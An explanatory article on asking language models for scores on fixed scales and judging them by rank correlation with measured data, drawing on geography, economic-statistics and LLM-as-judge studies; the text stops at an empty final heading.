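# Asking language models for scores on a fixed scale and judging them by rank correlation with ground truth

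## How is a model's score compared with ground truth?

A large language model is a program that continues text, so researchers can use it as a rater by phrasing a question whose natural continuation is a number. They describe an item, ask the model to rate it on a scale with stated ends, such as 0.0 to 9.9, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of items. They then compare the scores with ground truth, which is measured data or human labels for the same items, and summarize the comparison in one number. This is often Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which compares how the two sets of values order the items and ignores the size of the values.

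Geography is a convenient example of the procedure because many facts about places have been measured. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had five models rate places across the world on attributes such as population density and rainfall. They mainly wanted to study bias, including bias in how the models rated the people of different regions. But a biased rating is hard to interpret if the model knows nothing about the place, so they first tested what the models knew.

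### The prompt

The group had worked out most of its prompt, the text given to the model, a year earlier. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models to predict facts about places, meaning they trained the models further on examples with correct answers. Coordinates alone were a poor way to identify a place. When asked for the population density at a point in midtown Manhattan, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 returned 5.2 given only the latitude and longitude, and the correct answer, 9.0, when also given the address and a list of nearby places.

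The prompt gives each place's coordinates, then its address from the neighbourhood up to the country, then the ten nearest named places within 100 kilometres, each with its distance and compass direction. For the Manhattan point, the list starts with the Theater District, 0.6 km to the south-west. The address and the list come from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The last line gives the topic and the scale, from 0.0 to 9.9.

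In the 2023 work, when the true values were unevenly distributed, Manvi and colleagues sorted them into 100 bins with the same number of places in each and trained the models on the bin numbers. A 9.0 for population density therefore meant that a place was denser than about nine tenths of places. They used 100 steps because this worked better than a coarser scale such as 1 to 5.

The 2024 study dropped the fine-tuning because extra training on particular data could itself introduce or exaggerate the biases under study. A model that answers without such training works "zero-shot" and has to infer the meaning of 9.0 from the wording alone. The models mostly failed to answer the old prompt, so Manvi and colleagues put three sentences in front of it. The first describes the place as a random draw from all human-populated locations on Earth, the second requires a rating "relative to all other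 human-populated locations on Earth", and the third fixes the form of the reply, "My answer is X.X."

The middle sentence is the most important because it sets the reference class, the set of items that a score is relative to. GPT-4 Turbo answered 9.5 for the Manhattan point. Given that sentence, the 9.5 describes midtown Manhattan's population density relative to other inhabited places in the world, not in people per square kilometre. Refusals also stopped being a problem, as every model answered at least 99% of the requests on the topics with known true values.

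### From probabilities to a single score

A model writes its reply, including the score, one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a piece of one. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which is two, "pic" and "nic". At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its dictionary, which has 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, then the model computes probabilities for the next one.

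Models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Researchers use it by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to 0. Each item then gets the same or nearly the same score every time, though Conde and colleagues warn that many commercial models still vary a little at that setting.

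A score such as 6.7 takes three tokens: "6", "." and "7". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "My answer is" the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.5 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the 6, and the output does not reflect how probable the 7 was. The output may also not be the most probable score overall. Suppose the decimal point is certain, the most probable decimal after the 6 is 7, with a probability of 0.4, and the most probable decimal after the 7 is 5, with a probability of 0.9. Then 6.7 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 7.5 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, yet the output is 6.7. Manvi and colleagues say only that greedy decoding "likely" finds the most probable rating, reasoning that the first digit matters most. They also tried averaging over the probabilities of the first digit, which gives finer scores but requires probabilities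 that some companies do not provide.

Greedy decoding also produces tied scores, because the study covered 2,000 places and the scale has only 100 values. Even if a model used every value equally often, 20 places would share each score.

### The true values

Manvi and colleagues chose the 2,000 places by combining a draw that favours populous areas with a rule that puts each new point as far as possible from the earlier ones. The sample therefore covers the globe without consisting mostly of near-empty land. The prompt's description of the sample as a random draw from all inhabited places is not quite accurate. This matters little when comparing rankings, but even correct scores would not necessarily spread evenly from 0.0 to 9.9.

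The study used six topics with ground truth. Population density comes from WorldPop, a research group that publishes global population grids. Subnational infant mortality rates come from CIESIN, an earth-science data centre. The ratio of built-up to other land and the intensity of light at night come from satellite data, while average temperature and annual precipitation come from high-resolution climate maps. Manvi and colleagues included the two climate topics as a check because their patterns are simple and distinct. The other four test knowledge of where people live and how well off they are.

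Ground truth depends on how researchers define the value at a point. The 2024 paper describes areas of 25 square kilometres. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) reran the test on the same 2,000 places and, following the 2023 method, read the data from a window of 25 by 25 pixels, which is about 25 km on each side, or some 625 square kilometres. They also noticed that the 2023 method kept only non-negative pixels. The climate maps store temperature in tenths of a degree Celsius, so this rule would exclude every place with an average below freezing, and they changed it. The maps they used also date from different years, with built-up land from 2014, night lights from 2016 and population from 2020.

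### From scores to one coefficient

The researchers order the places by the model's score and replace each score with its rank, which is its position in that order. Places with the same score each get the average of the ranks they would have filled. The researchers rank the true values in the same way, and ρ measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

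If a model scores four places with 20, 300, 4,000 and 25,000 people per square kilometre as 4.1, 6.0, 6.2 and 9.5, ρ is exactly 1 because the scores put the places in the right order. ρ depends only on this order, so it is unaffected by the step from 6.0 to 6.2 representing a thirteenfold rise in density and the larger step from 6.2 to 9.5 only a sixfold one. If the model had swapped the two middle places, ρ would be 0.8.

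Manvi and colleagues chose rank correlation because they wanted to know whether the score goes up when the true value goes up, not by how much. Their 2023 paper had used Pearson's correlation, which works on the raw numbers and suited models trained to give evenly spread scores. A zero-shot model hasn't been shown what a 5.1 or an 8.3 should mean on every topic, and its scores often bunch towards one part of the scale.

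With greedy decoding, they obtained these values of ρ:

| Model | Infant mortality | Population density | Built-up land | Night-time light | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
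| Llama 2 70B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All thirty correlations are clearly positive, so the scores reflect geographic knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo leads on every topic except built-up land, where Gemini Pro is slightly ahead. Every model ranks places better by infant mortality than by population density. This is plausible because someone who knows only a place's country or region can already guess a good deal about its infant mortality, whereas population density can differ greatly between a town and the next valley. Wongso and colleagues give much the same explanation for a similar gap in their results.

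Most of the models' knowledge seems to depend on place names. When Manvi and colleagues removed the coordinates from the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ρ on population density fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Removing either the address or the list of nearby places lowered it to 0.69, a small loss, presumably because each can substitute for the other. In the 2026 rerun, five of the six main models reached at most 0.40 on population density from coordinates alone, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 0.70. All six reached at least 0.74 from the address alone.

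The table's results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five. The six main models in the rerun are "decision models", which return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. Given the full description of each place, they reached a ρ of 0.90 to 0.97 on temperature, compared with a best of 0.82 in the table (averaging over probabilities had already raised GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.89 in 2024). On population density they reached 0.72 to 0.83, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.76. The comparison is rough, because Wongso and colleagues averaged over the probabilities of all 100 scores instead of taking the top one, and also cleaned the ground truth. Still, it suggests that ranking places by temperature has become easy for these models, while population density remains harder.

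### Other uses of the same design

The same procedure is used for things other than places, probably most often for grading text, with experts' marks as ground truth. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlated models' scores with human experts' scores. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69 (ten studies used Pearson's and three used Spearman's). In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), ChatGPT 5 scored British university departments' descriptions of their research environment, and in one subject area its scores correlated with the official assessment at ρ = 0.82. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) gives a practical reason to prefer Spearman's coefficient in such work, namely that people mostly use the scores to rank articles. Political scientists ask models where a text stands between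 two poles. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) averaged such answers over many tweets or sentences to place US senators and party manifestos. The best models' positions correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from experts, crowdworkers or roll-call votes. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) covers sentiment and toxicity as well as political leaning.

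Psychologists who study language need "norms", average human ratings of how familiar or concrete a word is, and these are expensive to collect. Conde and colleagues had models rate the familiarity of English words, and the models' ratings reached a ρ of 0.8 with human ratings before any fine-tuning. Because the ground truth here is human opinion, they recommend checking how well different groups of human raters agree before judging the model's correlation. In other studies the model rates its own answers, and the ground truth is whether each answer was right. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) calls for a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares that scale with shorter and shifted ones.

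On any subject, the correlation coefficient depends on more than what the model knows. Llama 2 70B's 0.42 on average temperature may reflect ignorance of which places are hot, but the model also had to interpret a request to rate temperature from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to everywhere people live, which is an odd way to ask about a quantity normally measured in degrees. Its scores on this topic also differed from their mean by only 0.31 points on average, so a great many places must have had the same score or scores a tenth of a point apart. Interpreting the coefficient therefore requires knowing what the prompt asked for, how the scores were spread over the scale, and how the coefficient treats scores spread that way.

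## How does asking for a score differ from asking for the value itself?

Manvi and colleagues asked their models for scores from 0.0 to 9.9, rather than for values in people per square kilometre, degrees Celsius and deaths per thousand births.

A direct value is the model's estimate in the quantity's own units. The model can sometimes recall it, because facts like the population of France and the height of Everest appear many times in its training text. A score for a neighbourhood's population density probably appears nowhere in that text, so the model has to judge where the neighbourhood ranks in the reference class and then convert that rank into a score. The prompt doesn't specify how to convert it. For a place denser than 80% of inhabited places, 8.0 is a reasonable score, but so is 5.0 if the model reserves the upper half of the scale for big cities.

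### A simple model of a score

The steps fit in one line:

score = round( g(estimate, reference class, scale) + noise )

The estimate is whatever information the model has about the quantity, and g is the model's own rule for turning an estimate into a position on the scale. Noise is anything else that raises or lowers an item's score, such as a famous name in the list of nearby places. Repeating the prompt under greedy decoding does not reveal this noise, because the score is the same each time. Rounding then moves the result to a value on the scale, and models often round more coarsely than the scale requires. The formula is a way to classify errors, and a language model need not carry out these steps in this order, or at all.

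Rank correlation depends only on order, so g doesn't affect it as long as g preserves order, whether the model spreads the items from 0.0 to 9.9 or squeezes them between 6 and 8. This means that even an ambiguous scale can leave ρ unchanged. For example, "all other human-populated locations on Earth" could mean every inhabited square kilometre, most of which are thinly settled, so a quiet suburb would score near the top. It could also mean locations weighted by population, which would put the same suburb much lower. The two readings give very different scores but the same ρ, provided that the model uses one of them consistently.

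When scores are rounded, the shape of g affects ρ because it determines which items get the same score. Suppose g is linear, with 0.0 for empty land and 9.9 for 40,000 people per square kilometre. Each step of 0.1 then covers about 400 people per square kilometre, and every place with fewer than about 200 gets 0.0. Although g preserves order, rounding erases the order among these sparsely populated places. A rule that adds the same number of points for each doubling of density would keep most of that order.

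In an invented example with five cities, a model estimates each city's population density at half its true value. Its scoring function g gives 6.0 points for 500 people per square kilometre and adds 0.8 points for each doubling.

| City | True density | Direct value | g(estimate) | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 6.0 | +0.1 | 6.1 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6.8 | +0.6 | 7.4 |
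| C | 4,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | −0.8 | 6.8 |
| D | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8.4 | +0.5 | 8.9 |
| E | 16,000 | 8,000 | 9.2 | −1.0 | 8.2 |

The direct values are badly wrong but put the cities in perfect order, so their ρ is 1. The scores swap B with C and D with E, so their ρ is 0.8. Nobody could spot these swaps from the scores without knowing the true densities. The scores look sensible, since all five are in the upper part of the scale, where cities belong, and the two densest cities have the two highest scores.

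The errors in the direct values leave the ranking intact here only because they all go in the same direction. If the model had doubled city B's density and halved city C's, it would have answered 4,000 for B and 2,000 for C, reversing their order.

### When the reference class shifts

Rank correlation can fall when g changes from item to item, which happens when the reference class shifts. Linguists see the same problem in adjectives. In *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019), "Mary is tall" means that Mary's height exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on a comparison class, the set of people or things the speaker compares her with. If the sentence names no class, the system uses the set of everything. Human listeners instead infer the class from what is being described. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) gives the example of basketball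 players: a "short" one is short for a basketball player, while a "tall" one is tall for a person.

A model could do the same with places. The prompt gives the whole inhabited world as the reference class, but it also includes an address that ends with a country, and much of what people write about a town compares it with others in the same country. Suppose one country has places with 100, 200 and 400 people per square kilometre and another has places with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. A model that judges each place mainly by its own country's standards, with a small allowance for the second country being denser, might score the first three places 2.0, 5.0 and 8.0 and the second three 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. ρ would then be 1 within each country but 0.71 across all six places, even if the model had estimated every density correctly.

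Places within a country usually differ less than places across the world, so ordinary noise should hurt the within-country rankings more than the worldwide ranking. If the worldwide ranking is worse, a shifting reference class is a likely cause.

A direct value has no such difficulty. A thousand people per square kilometre is the same density in Belgium and in Mongolia.

### How good are the direct values?

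Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment, CO2 emissions per person and maternal mortality. With about 200 countries per statistic, this came to 2,225 questions per model. The prompt showed a worked example for Switzerland and told the model to give only the number. For each answer they computed a relative error,

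error = |a − b| / max(a, b),

where a is the model's answer and b the World Bank's figure. A correct answer has an error of 0. An answer that is half or double the true figure has an error of 0.5, and one that is off by a factor of ten has an error of 0.9.

Most models had an average error near 0.4, which corresponds to being off by a factor of about 1.7, and the best reached 0.19. Average error was higher for poorer countries: 0.48 for low-income countries against 0.35 for high-income ones, and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa against 0.32 for North America. Error also varied greatly by statistic, and the lowest average for any model was 3.6%, on population.

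Such errors would change a ranking more when the true values are closer together. National populations range from about ten thousand to well over a billion, so an error of a factor of 1.7 moves a country only a few places. Unemployment rates mostly lie within a few percentage points of each other, so the same error could move a country from the middle of the list to near the end. A model can therefore have a smaller relative error on unemployment than on population but a lower rank correlation.

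Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, did use Spearman's coefficient on direct values. These researchers at the Bank of England gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and let them supply the number. They also tried to get at the answer without the model's text. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Buckmann and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 3 8B, and fitted a linear model that predicts the statistic from them. They always tested it on counties in states that it had not seen in training. These are some of the values of ρ for US counties:

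| Statistic | Text answer | Linear model on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GDP per capita | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Business establishments per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The text answer does as well as the hidden states or slightly better on common statistics, but much worse on rarer ones. For burglaries in EU regions, the text answers tended to rank the regions in reverse order (ρ = −0.43), while the hidden states gave a ρ of 0.62. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Qwen QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its base model, but it did clearly better only on the three county statistics where the base model was worst.

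The linear model learns from true values, while the language model answers in text without them, so part of the linear model's advantage may come from learning which kinds of county have many overdue mortgages. But a few dozen examples were usually enough, and Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network without any true values for the statistic in question. The network learned from the true values of other statistics and from the language model's own text answers, and it still beat those answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points of correlation. At least part of the gap therefore seems to arise between the hidden state and the printed number.

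A direct value, like a score, is an imperfect measure of the model's estimate. It is affected by noise and rounding. Except for population, the text answers clustered on a few distinct values, much as scores do. A low ρ on direct values therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information. This evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Buckmann and colleagues left the largest open models for later work.

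### What a score gains and what it loses

The clearest advantage of a score is that it needs no unit, so researchers can ask for one even where no direct value exists, such as for how familiar a word is or how good an article is. A score is also easy to process. Buckmann and colleagues put considerable effort into extracting numbers from answers with inconsistent formats and units, and Moayeri and colleagues obtained a usable number for 88.9% of their questions. A scale with 100 allowed answers also lets researchers ask for the probability of each answer, which is how the decision models in the 2026 rerun work.

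Researchers often say that asking for a score also reduces refusals, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the 2024 geography study, the old and new prompts both asked for a score on the same scale, so the new wording ended the refusals. Wording also affects how often models answer when asked for the value itself. For US companies, Llama 3 8B gave a debt-to-equity ratio 79% of the time when Buckmann and colleagues asked a plain question, and every time when they gave it a sentence to complete. Models can still refuse to give scores on sensitive topics. GPT-6 Luna refused 8.8% of Wongso and colleagues' requests to rate the intelligence of a place's residents.

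Scores also put different topics on one scale, so readers may make comparisons that they could not make between degrees and deaths per thousand. Manvi and colleagues compared how far scores typically lay from their mean. Averaged over the models, this spread was about 0.4 to 0.5 points on sensitive topics such as residents' morality, and 1.91 on infant mortality. They interpreted the small spread on sensitive topics as a sign of caution, which is plausible. But the spread was also only 0.71 for average temperature, where there is no obvious reason for caution. The models may simply use a flatter g for temperature. Points on one topic are comparable with points on another only if g is the same for both, and the prompt does not ensure that.

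The losses all follow from the private g. A score of 8.0 does not mean twice the density of a 4.0, and readers can't tell from it how many people live in a place. A score is also hard to prove wrong. Moayeri and colleagues found an answer that was off by almost exactly a factor of ten. They also found that 13 of the 20 models came closest to the figures for 2021, which suggests that the information in those models was going out of date. Scores could not have revealed either problem. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), another study of models' scores for research articles, openly accepts this loss and treats the accuracy of a score as irrelevant. That is reasonable for sorting articles, but it would not suit someone who needs to know how many people live near a river that floods.

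### Asking both ways

Manvi and colleagues found that, when scoring population density, their models ranked places in Africa and India too low on average. They remark that the models can give the populations of these areas when asked for the numbers, and take the low scores to suggest "the lack of a more intuitive understanding" of density there. They show no data for the population answers, and several other explanations are possible.

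Population and density are different quantities. Dividing a population by an area is easy, but the model needs both figures for the same piece of land. Models can sometimes give densities directly. For example, Llama 3 8B's text answers ranked German districts by density with a ρ of 0.83. Models may not be able to do this for districts in Uganda or Bihar.

The size of the areas may matter even more. A model can estimate India's population to within a few per cent, as the best results in *WorldBench* suggest for countries in general. It can still be far off for a particular patch of 25 square kilometres, because the national figure contains no information about how people are spread within the country.

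India's scores would also be lower if the model compared Indian places with the rest of India instead of the world. A farming district on the Ganges plain with 1,000 people per square kilometre is ordinary for India but very dense by world standards. This explanation fits India better than Africa, much of which is thinly populated.

Ranks always add up to the same total, so a model that ranks some places too high must rank others too low. Some of the apparent underrating of Africa and India could therefore come from the model overrating other places.

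A simple control would separate some of these explanations. A researcher could ask for each place's density in people per square kilometre, ask for its score in a separate conversation, and compute each set of answers' rank correlation with the ground truth. The conversations need to be separate because a model that has just written "1,100 people per square kilometre" might base its score on that figure. Both questions should describe the place identically, and the comparison should include only places with usable answers to both.

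If the direct values rank the places well and the scores do not, the problem is in the scoring, and Manvi and colleagues would be roughly right that the models fail to use the information they have. If both rank the places badly in the same regions, the models probably lack the information or cannot express it as any kind of number. Their hidden states might help show which. The scores could also rank the places better than the direct values do, for example if a model can tell a crowded place from an empty one but has never seen figures for either. A third correlation, between the scores and the direct values, shows whether the two sets of answers contain the same errors.

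The geography studies of 2024 and 2026 asked only for scores, while *WorldBench* and Buckmann and colleagues asked only for values. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, came close to comparing the two, but used pairwise questions instead of scores. They asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for numbers such as river lengths, mountain heights and city populations. Separately, they asked which of two items had the higher or lower value, presenting each pair in both orders. If the models had compared their own numbers, the two sets of answers would have agreed.

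For every model, the ranking implied by its direct values was right more often than its choices between pairs, and the smallest models chose barely better than chance. The order in which the question named the two items had a large influence. Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Models of every size also tended to pick the better-known item, though this effect was smaller. The larger models relied more on their direct values when choosing, especially where those values were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but they sometimes seemed to settle on an answer and then produce figures to support it.

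These results give some support to Manvi and colleagues' interpretation. A pairwise question involves no scale, reference class or private g, yet the models still did worse than if they had compared their own numerical estimates. A model evidently does not always base a comparison on the figure it would give if asked for the value. Scoring places one at a time avoids errors from the order in which they are mentioned, but a bias toward famous places could well remain. It would raise Manhattan's score and lower that of a crowded district that English-language text seldom mentions. However, the models were small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that the gap may be narrower in the strongest models.

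### When the direct value becomes a lookup

Many models can now search the web or query a database, so a model asked directly for a value can look it up instead of recalling it. In *WorldBench*, the average error of Cohere's model fell from 0.416 to 0.231 when it could retrieve documents from the internet, and the gap between its errors for rich and poor countries almost disappeared.

Statistical agencies are building tools for this purpose. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which the language model turns the user's question into a structured query to an official database. The database returns the published number, so the model produces no figures itself. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* similarly lets an AI agent search the bank's catalogue and fetch data from it. In an example from the World Bank's *Model Context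 Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination*, a user asks for Nigeria's GDP growth in 2020, and the assistant sends a request with the code for that statistic, the country code NGA and the year.

A lookup can also fail. The IMF group asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the seven G7 economies from 2018 to 2025, as given in the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The answers were correct 34% of the time when the group repeated the request in one conversation and 17% of the time in separate conversations, according to the blog Conversable Economist in *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026). With the publication loaded into ChatGPT, 14% of the answers were correct. Models also have difficulty writing database queries. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tested them on questions in English and Dutch, and by the strict measure only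 3% to 12% of their queries returned the right result.

The control requires switching the tools off, because a model that looks up each place's density in WorldPop would rank the places perfectly against WorldPop, and the result would show only that the lookup worked. Tools help less when the model is asked for a score, because after finding the density it still has to decide what score to give 1,100 people per square kilometre on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9.

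## Does the choice of scale change the scores?

The numbers a researcher chooses for the two ends of a scale affect how people interpret the scores between them. Survey researchers found decades ago that people do not treat a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 as equivalent to a +2 on a scale from −5 to +5, although both are seven steps above the bottom.

### What a minus sign means to people

*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment in which a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults in 1988 how successful they had been in life. Everyone answered on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. When both scales were recoded as 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 for the first group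 and 7.3 for the second.

Schwarz and colleagues think that people used the numbers to work out what the labels meant. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 but outright failure next to a −5, and someone with an ordinary life has not failed. A second test with 101 students suggests that a dislike of giving oneself a negative mark doesn't explain the effect, because the pattern was the same for the half who rated themselves and the half who rated their parents. Another 22 students read somebody else's answers and guessed at the facts behind them. They guessed that a person who had rated their satisfaction with their health as −4 had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 times for a person who had chosen the equivalent 1 on the other scale. Schwarz and Hippler (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the effect again in ratings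 of six German politicians. All six got better ratings on the scale from −5 to +5, whether people answered by post or by telephone.

The minus signs also made the answers cluster more closely. On the signed ladder, 58% of the adults chose +2 or +3, while 40% chose the equivalent 7 or 8 on the ladder without minus signs. People who have had more success than failure can choose only from the upper half of a signed scale, so more of them choose the same step.

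### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether language models are also sensitive to the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo and colleagues had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which differed in three features:

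- format: any number within the range, or whole numbers only
- range: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- sign: centred on 0, such as −5 to +5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10

To compare scales, they converted each score r on a scale from a to b into a normalized score, z = (r − a) / (b − a), which is 0 at the bottom of the scale and 1 at the top. For each of the 40 pairs of scales that differ in only one feature, they computed how far a text's normalized score moved on average and how many texts moved into a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

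| Feature changed | Average move | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

So changing one feature moves a score by about a tenth of the scale and puts about one text in five into another category.

Rounding explains some of this movement. If scores were spread evenly over the scale, rounding them to three points would move them by 0.125 on average, and the measured effect of switching format on a 3-point scale was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the measured 0.078. Some of the remaining movement may be chance, because the three open models ran at a temperature of 1. The experiment did not include a second run on the same scale, so there is no baseline for how much scores vary by chance.

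Chance and rounding cannot explain the results for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of comments changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. On signed scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the most toxic third, compared with 12% to 22% on the unsigned ones. The prompt told the models to give a harmless comment the lowest score, but they seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" and used the upper half of the scale for everything worse. The German adults did something similar. Political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites, so negative numbers suit them, but toxicity has no opposite for the negative half to describe. Jo and colleagues recommend an unsigned scale for such qualities, though toxicity was the only one they tested.

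Adding a rubric, under which the model scored aspects such as insults, profanity and threats before giving the final score, changed the sensitivity by at most 0.007. The rubric should have steadied the scores if they had moved because the criteria were vague. The small change suggests that the instability comes from g, the model's own rule for turning a judgement into a number, which a rubric does not specify. More reasoning helped the three open models slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016 on average.

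### Ranges with awkward ends

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the two numbers in the prompt. Their main judge, GPT-5-mini, scored its own answers to sets of test questions on 13 ranges, at a temperature of 0. The prompt asked for a single score between the given minimum and maximum and did not say what either end meant. Kim and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests:

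| Range | Mean score | Answers that moved more than 10 points from their 0 to 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 5.0% |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |

The same answers scored 7.5 points lower when the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48. When the judging prompt was in Korean, the share of answers whose scores moved more than 10 points on the second range rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

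The endpoints of a range can affect scores as well as its width. In a further test on six sets of questions, Kim and colleagues compared scores on several ranges with scores on 0 to 100. After conversion to 0 to 100, an average of 16.0% of scores from the 6.0 to 7.0 range differed by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% from the equally wide 6.2 to 7.2 range. The judge gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of all cases on the 6.2 to 7.2 range, apparently because it favours round numbers. A 7.0 converts to only 80 on that range, but to 100 on the range from 6.0 to 7.0.

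Telling judges explicitly that a perfect answer should get the maximum score helped a great deal where answers are either right or wrong. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it reduced the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Better judges' scores also generally changed less when the scale changed. When Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions, switching from a 0–5 scale to a 0.74–1.48 scale moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 99.1% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

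Few researchers would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The ordinary ranges in the table differ by about 4 points at most, but that still matters when comparing averages from different studies.

### Agreement with human raters

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the scale on which models agree best with people. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, 25 from each, and involved judging things such as the similarity of two sentences, the quality of a summary and the toxicity of a statement. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, and the students waited about a week or more before scoring the same items on a different scale.

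Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. According to Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, it is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. In the version that measures absolute agreement,

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance),

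where rater variance arises when some raters give higher scores than others across the board. A second version measures consistency and leaves the rater variance out. Suppose people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1, but the absolute ICC is only 0.77 because the model is always one point too high. If it were always two points too high, the absolute ICC would be 0.45.

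Li and colleagues used the absolute version of the ICC to compare the average human score for each item with the average model score. The ICC was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Overall agreement was therefore highest on 0 to 5, but the lead over 0 to 100 is small for 150 items. Agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and on 0 to 10 for chatbot answers.

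The poor result for 0 to 10 may have more to do with the human raters than with the models. Agreement between the six men and the models fell from 0.839 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.751 on 0 to 10, while for the six women it fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men, but not the women, also agreed less with each other on 0 to 10 than on the other scales. A few inconsistent raters among the twelve could produce the drop.

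Li and colleagues also compared each model's own scores across the three scales, using all the items in the six collections. The average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for chatbot answers. Toxicity scores look stable here, but Jo and colleagues found toxicity the least stable of their three topics. The most likely reason is that all three of Li and colleagues' scales start at 0, so there were no negative toxicity scores for the models to interpret.

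### Which changes affect ρ?

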